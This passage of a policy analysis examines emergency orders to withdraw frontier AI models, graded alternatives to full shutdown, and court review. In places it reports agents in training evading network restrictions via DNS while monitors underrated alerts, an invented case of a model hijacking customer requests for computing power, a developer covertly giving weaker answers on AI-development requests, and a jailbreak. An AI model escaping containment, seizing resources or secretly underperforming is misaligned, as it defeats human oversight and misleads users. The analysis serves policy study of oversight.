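Anthropic's defence would have depended on two phrases in the bill. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that other public models gave the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", and Anthropic could not have met that requirement by showing that GPT-5.5 could write the same answer. Evidence that the vulnerabilities were already known would have been more useful. The two phrases suggest different answers to whether a fault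 still matters when rival models have it too, and Congress should decide which is right.

The order would probably have been better under the FRONTIER Act, which lets the secretary define a restriction by the safeguards in place. Lutnick could have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 online if it blocked Amazon's technique, and he would not have needed to sort users by nationality. Anthropic would also have known from the start what it had to do, although it might still have taken the model offline while it built the new classifier.

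California's standard would have been the hardest to meet. According to David Sacks, Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model, which would satisfy the condition that a company will not act. But the public evidence of an imminent catastrophe was weak, and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure would have counted against a complete shutdown, since a narrower repair eventually worked.

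### Arguments for a dedicated power

Before the June order, Amodei proposed a power to block or reverse deployments that outside assessors find too risky. The case for it is strong. A company that holds back a dangerous model alone may lose customers to a rival that releases one, so even a cautious developer has reason to take chances. A law that applies to all developers removes much of that pressure. It also gives them a published standard to meet, which is better than learning the government's view from a telephone call with a 90-minute deadline.

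Such a law would also benefit Anthropic, because a large company can afford assessors more easily than a start-up can. But Anthropic's position is more credible because it continued to support the principle after losing two models to an order. The proposal's main limitation is its focus on deployment, because a power to block releases would not have covered the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

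Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that current law does not ensure that developers can shut down their most powerful models. The bill would require them to maintain that ability at all times, even if the government never issues an order. This is probably its most useful provision, and even opponents of emergency orders could accept it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard". His group had criticized the June order, so it evidently sees a written procedure as protection against arbitrary decisions.

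Others want officials to be able to act before harm occurs. Once an AI system has copied itself to outside machines or helped someone release a pathogen, a recall may no longer work, and an order that had to wait for 10 deaths would then be useless. A mistaken order usually does less harm, because a company can switch a hosted model back on. This argument is convincing for short orders about severe and irreversible dangers. It is weaker for a fault that a company can repair in days, and it does not justify a long shutdown on the same thin evidence.

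### Arguments against it

Opponents can argue that a government might use the power for political ends. A federal judge found in March that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and three months later another department ordered the company's newest models offline. The two actions may have been unconnected, but a company could not have proved that on June 12. A permanent power would let a president threaten any developer that displeased him, and the threat might work without a written order. State governments have political motives too. CalMatters notes that observers widely expect Newsom to run for president.

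Error is a more ordinary danger. Officials would be judging new technology within hours, often on information from a competitor or an anxious supplier. If they were wrong, some of the harm would fall on hospitals, businesses and security teams that had done nothing wrong. Officials may order too many shutdowns, because the harm from an unnecessary one is spread among many users and is harder to see than the public disaster they risk by leaving a dangerous model online. Companies might also look less hard for faults, since any they reported could lead to an order.

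Officials could also use a shutdown power to control speech. Millions of people use these models to write, read and ask about politics, so an official could threaten a shutdown to change a model's answers about an election. The Kill Switch Act leaves some room for such threats because its examples of lost control include a model that disobeys its developer's instructions in "another high-stakes context", and an official could say that an election is one. The FRONTIER Act is safer in this respect because it requires a risk of death, serious injury or property damage. Courts would also impose constitutional limits, but possibly not until after the election.

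These objections strongly support narrow triggers, written evidence and short-lived orders. They argue less strongly against having a dedicated power at all, because the government has already shown that it can stop a model without one. A well-written statute would make it harder to issue an order as open-ended and unexplained as Lutnick's, if it replaced the improvised powers instead of adding to them.

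The Kill Switch Act does not replace existing powers, so an official who could not meet its test could still use an export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any order that bypassed it. But Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could cite the same risk and claim that the new procedure did not apply. Congress could close that gap by extending this rule to any order that takes a frontier model away from American users, whatever reason the government gives.

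## Choosing a measure short of full shutdown

California's proposal would require the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary keep a model online if it has certain safeguards. An official applying either rule needs to know which milder measures exist, what risks each one leaves and how quickly a company can put it in place.

### From closer monitoring to full withdrawal

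The table lists ten measures in rough order of severity. The speeds are estimates for a hosted model whose developer has prepared for the measure.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing directly, but staff notice trouble sooner | Everything, until someone acts on an alert | Hours to weeks to extend |
| Blocking accounts | Known offenders | New or stolen accounts | Minutes |
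| Rate limits | Misuse that needs many requests | Harm that needs only a few | Minutes |
| Added classifiers | Dangerous requests of a known kind | Requests that the classifier misses | Days or weeks to train |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | Help beyond the weaker model's ability | Anything the weaker model can do | Minutes, once a classifier can pick out the requests |
| Removing tools or features | Direct action, such as browsing or running code | Written advice that a person can follow | Minutes to hours |
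| Access for vetted users only | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by vetted users or through their accounts | Hours with a list ready, otherwise weeks |
| Suspending internal use | Harm by the company's own agents | Public use | Seconds to hours |
| Pausing training | Harm during training, and new abilities | Models that already exist | Seconds to hours |
| Full withdrawal | All use of copies that the developer controls | Copies elsewhere, and rival models | Hours |

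The order is only approximate because the measures deal with different dangers. Limits on customers would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. If Anthropic had suspended its internal use of Fable 5, the public could still have used Amazon's jailbreak. An official should therefore work out where the danger comes from before deciding how severe to be.

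Several of the limits on public use would also have worked poorly against that jailbreak. Any customer might ask for help fixing code, so Anthropic would not have known which accounts to block. A rate limit would have achieved little because a single answer can contain a working attack program. Removing the model's tools would not have helped either, because it could have written such a program without them. The remaining options were a new classifier with rerouting, which is how Fable 5 returned, and access for vetted users only, which is how Mythos 5 returned.

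The severity of a restriction also depends on the customer. If a developer rerouted every coding question to a weaker model, someone who uses the chatbot for recipes would not notice, but a software company might feel it had lost the model altogether.

### "Deployment Corrections"

The idea of a graded response to a faulty AI model predates the June order by almost three years. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted it from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. The paper is mainly for developers and sorts the options into five groups: limits on who uses a model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purposes, and finally shutdown.

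A developer could shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, so that an agent loses track of a long task. It could also stop customers from training the model further for their own purposes (fine-tuning).

Their invented cases show why a measure that works for one incident fails for another. In the first, a company lets customers send many more prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and someone uses the agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company brings back a rate limit for everyone except pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This works because the campaign depends on sending many prompts.

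In the second case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters faster than its staff can repair them. The company's model soon gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but decides to withdraw it entirely because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

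A partial measure can also help staff find out what is wrong. In a third case, a model's unsatisfactory answers pass a limit of 3 per cent, and an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers. The security team studies the strange requests that still appear under those customers' names and concludes that someone has hacked the service. The team leader shuts the model down before dawn without waiting for the chief executive to wake. The team later discovers that the model had hijacked customers' requests to get more computing power.

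O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filters and a high one for shutdown, partly because monitoring systems raise false alarms. Staff begin to ignore alarms when too many are false, and shutting the model down after every alarm would often cut customers off unnecessarily. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers also need thresholds for acting and continuous logs of what the model is doing.

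The framework covers only models whose developer controls access, so it offers little help with open-weight models. It also focuses on models already on the market. Its list of measures does not include suspending internal use or pausing training, both of which OpenAI needed in 2026.

### California's Risk Containment Protocol and other staged plans

California's November report proposes a Risk Containment Protocol that would act on computing power, agents, internal access and deployment. For example, a developer might take chips away from a training run, revoke an agent's passwords, stop its own staff from using a model, or withdraw the model from customers.

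California's governor calls these protocols "verified", and CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down a model. This would be a considerable improvement on SB 53, which does not require developers to promise to halt anything.

The report also recommends corrective orders for less urgent problems. Such an order would suit a developer with patchy monitoring, because the state would have time to hear the company's objections first. It would be too slow to stop a model that is already attacking someone.

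Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would restrict one especially risky use and leave the model available for others. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give officials a measurement to use when setting the cap.

The AI Kill Switch Act lists fewer measures. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the Homeland Security secretary could order a developer to throttle, suspend or shut down a model. Throttling would slow an agent that is attacking many targets. None of the three measures clearly covers adding a new classifier or removing a single tool, though either might be enough to address a fault.

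Other plans set the response in advance, based on what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. A model approaching a yellow line requires stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on release or further development.

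OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two comparable thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Capability thresholds are useful for planning, but they would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, which was about its safeguards. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' published safety frameworks share no consistent approach to escalation and that clear thresholds for loss-of-control incidents are missing.

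In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a targeted alternative to a general halt in automated AI research. If the research passed a set danger threshold, they would have the government encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest projects to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, and they want preparations that would be worth having either way.

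*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers the most severe option, a coordinated halt to dangerous development and deployment. When only one model is withdrawn, users can switch to a rival with the same fault. A halt across all developers would address this problem, but it would cost far more than any measure in the table.

### What developers did in 2026

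OpenAI has used most of the internal measures since the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then set up a more limited and more secure way to run code, and assessed each job before letting it resume.

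In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards, which would have been impossible during a complete halt.

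OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring system added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

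The arrangement failed on September 20. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor caught this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it did not, staff were confused about whether to stop it.

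OpenAI then paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

In November the company announced a central stopping system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops getting output from the model within 35 seconds. The cutoff does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

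The White House and AI developers have also limited outsiders' access to models. According to AI Central, the White House restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to government-vetted partners for twelve days after its launch. OpenAI restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra and restored access to a model built for long tasks only with added monitoring. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra completely, a decision that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites as an example of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic paused some of its training environments.

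These examples are good evidence that a large developer can apply nearly every measure in the table, but weaker evidence that the measures prevent harm, because most of the information comes from the companies and nobody knows what would have happened without the measures. The companies also chose their own timing. OpenAI could spend two weeks improving its research environments because no official had set a deadline, but a company under an emergency order might have only hours.

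### When is a partial measure enough?

This invented example compares a partial measure with full withdrawal. Suppose a jailbreak lets criminals use a popular model to attack companies, and the chance of a serious attack is 1 per cent a day if nobody acts. Withdrawing the model would remove all the risk but cost its users and developer $50 million a day. Adding a new classifier would remove 80 per cent of the risk and cost them $5 million a day, mostly because it would block harmless requests.

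Withdrawal therefore costs an extra $45 million a day and removes an extra 20 per cent of the risk. It is worth the extra cost only if an attack would do enough damage:

**Break-even harm = extra daily cost ÷ (daily chance of an attack × extra share of risk removed)**

Here that is $45 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.2), or $22.5 billion. If an attack would do less damage than that, the classifier is a better choice than full shutdown. If the damage would be less than $625 million, the classifier costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

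Officials will rarely know how much damage an attack would do. Suppose they think it would probably cost $1 billion but might disable a power grid and cost $300 billion. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the cost of each measure plus the average daily harm that would remain under it.

| Chance that an attack would cost $300 billion | Do nothing | Classifier | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
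| None | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 5 per cent | 160 | 37 | 50 |
| 10 per cent | 309 | 67 | 50 |

Withdrawal replaces the classifier as the best choice when the chance of the worst case passes about 7 per cent. Two sensible officials could put that chance at 5 and 10 per cent, and neither could quickly prove the other wrong. They might also agree that $1 billion is by far the most likely figure, and at that figure withdrawal would waste money.

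The break-even harm is just as sensitive to how well the classifier works. It would fall from $22.5 billion to $9 billion if the classifier removed only half the risk, and rise to $450 billion if it removed 99 per cent. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure for its new classifier would be wrong to use here because it covers only Amazon's technique.

Learning sooner how bad an attack would be can greatly reduce the expected cost. In the 10 per cent case, if the problem lasts 20 days, keeping the model offline throughout costs $1 billion, and relying on the classifier throughout costs about $1.34 billion on average. If investigators can establish within two days how bad an attack would be, officials can withdraw the model for those two days and then choose the right measure for the other 18. The average total then falls to about $303 million.

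Using the classifier during the two days instead of withdrawing the model gives an average of about $337 million, which is only slightly worse. In this example, the investigation saves far more than the choice of first measure does, which is a reason to prefer a partial measure that leaves investigators something to study, as in the third case in "Deployment Corrections".

The calculation treats a $300 billion disaster as exactly 300 times as bad as a $1 billion one, and it puts no separate value on lives or irreversible damage. An official who cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average cost should therefore withdraw the model sooner than the calculation implies. Officials should be slower to withdraw it if they expect criminals to switch to a rival model, because withdrawal would then remove only part of the risk.

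### Delay and shared weaknesses

Critics of partial measures can point out that some failures happen too fast for such measures to work. O'Brien and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. In a failure that fast, a developer that spent an hour deciding whether a rate limit was enough would act too late. Even OpenAI's August rule allowed almost an hour between detecting a concern and pausing the activity.

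The best response is to start with a severe measure and relax it. When harm could be fast and irreversible, an official can order a short withdrawal, then let the model return with restrictions once investigators understand the fault. Withdrawal is practical for a hosted model because the developer can switch it back on. It is harder on a hospital that depends on the model, so developers should agree in advance which customers will keep access or get a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues recommend both starting with severe measures and making these agreements, although their second case shows how an exemption for trusted accounts can give attackers access.

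A list of milder options can also become an excuse for delay. Officials may feel that they have to try each one in turn, and a company will argue for the cheapest. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a firm that pulls its model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. The Boeing 737 MAX case is a warning against such delay. The FAA issued new instructions for pilots after the first crash and grounded the aircraft only after the second.

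The law can reduce this problem by requiring the least restrictive measure that is likely to work, with no duty to try weaker ones first. An order can also set a deadline for each partial measure. If a classifier has not passed its tests by Friday, for example, access could automatically narrow to vetted users. Automatic restrictions are risky when they depend on poor measurements, but a missed deadline is easy to verify.

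Having no milder options can also cause delay. If an attack in the invented example would cost $1 billion, doing nothing costs $10 million a day and withdrawal costs $50 million, so an official who can only withdraw the faulty model should leave it running. Adding a classifier lowers the cost to $7 million, which gives the official a reason to act. This is a strong argument for partial measures, especially for moderate faults, which are probably the most common.

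The hardest objection to answer is that one fault can defeat several measures at once. Suppose a classifier and a monitor each miss 20 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of attacks get past both, but this rises to 20 per cent if the same attacks fool both. Rerouting adds no protection when the classifier misses an attack, because the classifier decides which requests to reroute.

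OpenAI's DNS incidents involved a shared failure of this kind. Agents got past the network restrictions, and in some cases the monitoring system underrated the problem. Mediafax reports that some alerts were misread because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, which looked like proof that it had failed to get out. Perez raises the related problem that when agents run in many places, stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere.

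Developers can answer part of this objection by choosing measures that fail for different reasons. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. According to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026), Nvidia sells a monitor that runs on a separate chip, outside the software an agent might tamper with, and says it can stop an agent within milliseconds. Both claims come from the companies, so an official should want an outside test before relying on these measures instead of withdrawing a model.

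Faster switches also do not settle when to use them. Control Room's 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor gives the instruction to stop. In September, a reviewer was looking at the alert within 20 minutes of the breach, but the run continued for more than two hours.

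## Carrying out the order

A public model is harder to stop than a training run because customers reach it through many services, some of which belong to other companies. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. By 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*, programs that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 were getting an error message that pointed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

The order took effect on receipt, so Anthropic was arguably in breach if any foreigner used Fable 5 during the hours it took to comply. An order could avoid this by allowing a few hours for compliance and specifying which connections to cut first.

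### Finding and closing every route

The developer needs a list of every way to reach the model. Fable 5 was available in Anthropic's apps and through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) also lists Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's employees used the model too.

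Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, so the resellers had to hear from Anthropic. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in all its Copilot products the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement, and kept the other Claude models running. A developer therefore needs a contact at each reseller who can act on a Friday night, and preferably a contract that requires the reseller to act.

Customers may not know they are using a suspended model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them to check aliases and fallback rules as well as model names. An alias such as "latest" points to the newest model, so a sales tool could have started using Fable 5 on June 9 without anyone choosing it. A fallback rule could send requests to a suspended model whenever the usual one is busy.

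Agents in the middle of a task need a separate decision. Anthropic told developers that new sessions would run on another model and that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error, according to the Estonian site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). An abrupt stop is right when the agent itself is the danger, but otherwise it can do damage, for example by leaving a company's customer records half moved to a new database. For a fault like the Fable 5 jailbreak, the developer could refuse new work at once and give running agents a few minutes to save their progress. Programs that an agent has already started may keep running without the model, so the operator also has to look for scheduled jobs and cancel the agent's passwords.

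Chizhik (2026) argues in *Frontier model offline by official order* that a customer's own system design determines whether a withdrawal causes an outage or a smooth switch to another model. Even when the switch is smooth, Greenberg Traurig warns, a bank or hospital may have to check the substitute against its data rules and validation procedures before using it. Users should also be told when a switch happens. AI Central reports that, only days before the order, Anthropic had apologized for deliberately giving weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling anyone.

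To confirm the shutdown, staff should send test requests through every reseller and old alias, because an error message proves only that one name for the model no longer works. They should then search the server logs for answers the model sent after the cutoff. Greenberg Traurig tells customers to keep records of when access ended and what replaced it. A developer needs the same records in case the government later alleges a violation.

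### Why Americans lost access too

The directive told Anthropic to block foreign nationals. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company already blocked access from inside China, but that check uses location, so it cannot distinguish a French student in Boston from any other customer there.

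To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed a different check for each kind of user.

| User | What the company would normally know | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | Email address, payment details, rough location | Proof of citizenship or permanent residence, matched to the person typing |
| Employee of a business customer | The employer and perhaps a work email address | The employer's confirmation of each person's status, and separate logins |
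| Person using another company's app | Usually only which app sent the request | Checks by the app's maker on all its own users |
| Anthropic employee | Immigration status, from hiring records | A list of staff who could keep access |

A driving licence would not be enough, because foreign residents can get one. Even a passport check at sign-up would not stop people from sharing accounts. If a company checked 100 million people and wrongly admitted one in 10,000, it would let in 10,000 foreigners. Civil penalties under ECRA do not depend on intent, so shutting out everyone was the safe legal choice. Officials could have made a narrower response possible by promising not to penalize a company that made reasonable checks.

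The alternative was to apply for licences, which the law firm Steptoe notes would have had to cover all the affected foreign nationals. Steptoe also warns that global firms might have to decide by citizenship, instead of role, which lawyers and staff may use a tool. Employers have to be careful about this because American law limits discrimination by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of combining export-control checks with its checks on new workers' right to work.

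The worldwide shutdown was Anthropic's decision in the narrow sense that it could in principle have readmitted Americans as it verified them. But officials had spent that Friday asking it to take both models down for everyone, so they can hardly have seen the result as an unwanted side effect.

### What customers and defenders lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people," but that figure does not show how many depended on it. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the total cost. Some businesses that had built the models into their daily work stopped mid-task, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Ordinary continuity plans offered little help because they assume the supplier has failed and can fix the problem.

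The order probably did less damage than it would have a few months later, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and the older Claude models kept working. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would cause far more disruption.

In India, where developers had only begun trying Fable 5, the loss of trust may matter more than the lost work. Ashish Tandon, chief executive of the security company Indusface, told Business Standard (*Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*) that the episode broke the assumption that the best technology stays available to anyone who licenses it. He said the government had revoked the service within ninety minutes, but that was the deadline given in the telephone demand, and the shutdown took longer.

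Security professionals objected most strongly. By June 16 nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the order, up from just over 80 two days earlier. Alex Stamos, who organized the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research." Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, who probably already have models nearly as powerful.

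Fable 5's safeguards already sent many security questions to Opus 4.8, so most defenders lost less than the letter suggests. The few partners using Mythos 5 lost much more. Stamos's concern about precedent is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic showed the kind of caution he feared when it got Fable 5 back partly by adding a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### Allied governments and Chinese models

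The order did not exempt allied countries. France's president responded publicly that Europe could not depend on AI that someone else might cut off overnight, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, AM.ee reports. He pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips.

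Critics of the order argue that it will push other countries to build their own models or use Chinese ones. The R Street Institute called it an effective advertisement for sovereign alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* draws a comparison with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis helped persuade Europe to build Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built another, and together the three spent tens of billions of dollars.

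The comparison explains the motive well, but few countries could act on it. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of training the leading models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Most countries could at best run someone else's open-weight model on their own machines, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

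That would currently mean accepting a weaker model. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed a full attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a foreign security team using a public American model with its safeguards on may see a smaller gap.

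Chinese models also carry political risk, because Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future weights. A country that had already downloaded a model could keep using it after a sudden cutoff, but might fall behind as newer models came out. It is plausible that such orders drive allies away, but the evidence so far consists of warnings and plans. There are no figures showing that many customers left American models because of this order.

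### The government's case for interrupting service

The administration essentially held that a short interruption would do less harm than a serious attack. David Sacks said officials considered the problem easy to resolve and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe.

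This is a good argument for a pause of a day or two. A hosted model comes back when the developer switches it on, whereas a hospital may spend months recovering from an attack. The argument is weaker when nobody knows how long the pause will last. The June order ran "until further notice", so customers could not tell whether to wait or pay to move to a competitor. Some customers will pay for the move even if the model returns quickly. The government could have reduced that cost at no risk to security by giving a date for its next decision.

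Officials also published no estimate of the cost of the interruption or the likelihood of an attack. Without these estimates, the argument would justify pausing almost any capable model, since a serious attack can always be made to look worse than a few lost days of work.

### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot block its users with an error message, as happened with Fable 5. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them offline, and the developer cannot see the copy or switch it off. In 2023, Meta meant to share its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests, and developers built modified versions.

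An order to a download platform can still slow a model's spread. The platform can delete the page and reject new uploads of the same file, which it recognizes by a digital fingerprint. Even a slight change to the file changes the fingerprint, so staff would also have to look for renamed, compressed and retrained versions. Foreign platforms might ignore the order. These steps would stop casual users far more effectively than determined criminals.

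Officials may have more control over the largest models through hosting companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than a home computer's memory, so most people who want the full model have to use a company that hosts it. Officials could order such companies to stop offering it. A customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights privately is harder to find, and searching every customer's files would intrude on many innocent businesses. These measures also wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own laptops.

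The best time to restrict an open-weight model is before its weights are published. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the full weights by July 27. The British and American testers reported on July 23, so if they had found an intolerable danger, there would still have been a few days to persuade Moonshot or the Chinese government to hold the weights back.

Once a model is published, officials mostly have to reduce the harm it can do. Careful users will adopt a safer version if the developer releases one, though criminals will not. Software companies can fix the flaws the model is good at finding.

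### Rehearsing a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and California wants them to prove they can do so. In a convincing test, an outside inspector would hold ordinary accounts with the developer and each reseller, telephone the person on duty at an unannounced time of the inspector's choosing, and measure how long it took for the last of those accounts to stop working.

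The telephone call should be tested as much as the software. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that officials wanted to speak to Dario Amodei on June 12 and that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the company offered other senior executives until he was free. Whichever side is right about the delay, the two had evidently not agreed in advance on who could take such a call. Each developer should name an official contact and a deputy, with written authority to switch off a model without waiting for the chief executive. Anthropic has since promised a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The team would help Anthropic learn of faults sooner, but it would need the same authority to act on them.

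A drill might have caught the problems in OpenAI's September incident, when the automatic stop failed and staff were then unsure whether to intervene. Knight Capital's 2012 trading disaster is an even better example. Technicians had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one, which began sending out millions of unwanted orders. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the losses grew. Their list of machines was incomplete, and nobody had practised the emergency procedure.

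Rushed patches for flaws discovered by AI also caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A hastily written classifier or a sudden switch to another model could fail in the same way, although these outages were not model shutdowns.

A drill on a live service can interrupt paying customers, but companies could limit it to a few minutes and a small share of traffic. Developers also retire old models regularly, and with little extra effort they can use each retirement to find forgotten aliases and resellers, although customers get notice and have time to move. The Chinese emergency guidelines that Zhang and colleagues describe ask providers to prepare beforehand and assess their own response afterwards. A drill lets a company make that assessment before an incident.

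Outside inspectors can confirm that known ways of accessing the model have been shut off, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. The developer may have overlooked a copy on a research server, or someone may have stolen the weights. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by comparing the developer's list of copies with its storage records and with the machines its cloud suppliers say it is using.

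The drill should also cover switching the model back on. In July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds afterwards, so customers who had bought access through a reseller waited longer.

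## Court review and the evidence for lifting an order

A company must obey an emergency order before any judge has looked at it, so court review helps only if it comes while the model is still offline. No judge ruled on the June order during the 18 days it lasted. Export control law protects the government from most lawsuits, and the customer that sued dropped its case once the models came back online.

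### What a court can still decide

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally requires most federal agencies to consult the public before issuing rules, and it lets people harmed by a decision ask a judge whether it was arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from these requirements. A similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure.

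If Anthropic had sued in June, it therefore could not have used the APA to argue that one disputed report was too little evidence. It could have argued that Lutnick had acted entirely outside his legal powers (an ultra vires claim), but the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) makes such claims very hard to win. In that case, the Commerce Department had barred a Chinese textile company from receiving most American exports because of alleged forced labour. The company argued that Congress had allowed such restrictions only for threats like weapons and terrorism.

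The judges refused to suspend the listing. They required proof that the department had broken a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and held that an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. They gave the department extra deference on national security. They also relied on a catch-all clause in ECRA that lets the secretary take any other necessary action that no law prohibits.

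This ruling weakens the best argument against the June letter, which is that using a hosted model is not a "release" of technology. That argument depends largely on BIS's own regulations, and the judges doubted that breaking a regulation can support an ultra vires claim. ECRA provides a more promising argument, because the statute itself specifically prohibits using its emerging-technology section to control informational materials. But Anthropic would still have had to persuade a judge that this prohibition clearly covers a chatbot's answers.

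Constitutional claims have a better chance. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court, and section 4821 mentions only the APA. Changji Esquel also had a constitutional claim but did not rely on it when asking for an injunction, so the D.C. Circuit did not decide it.

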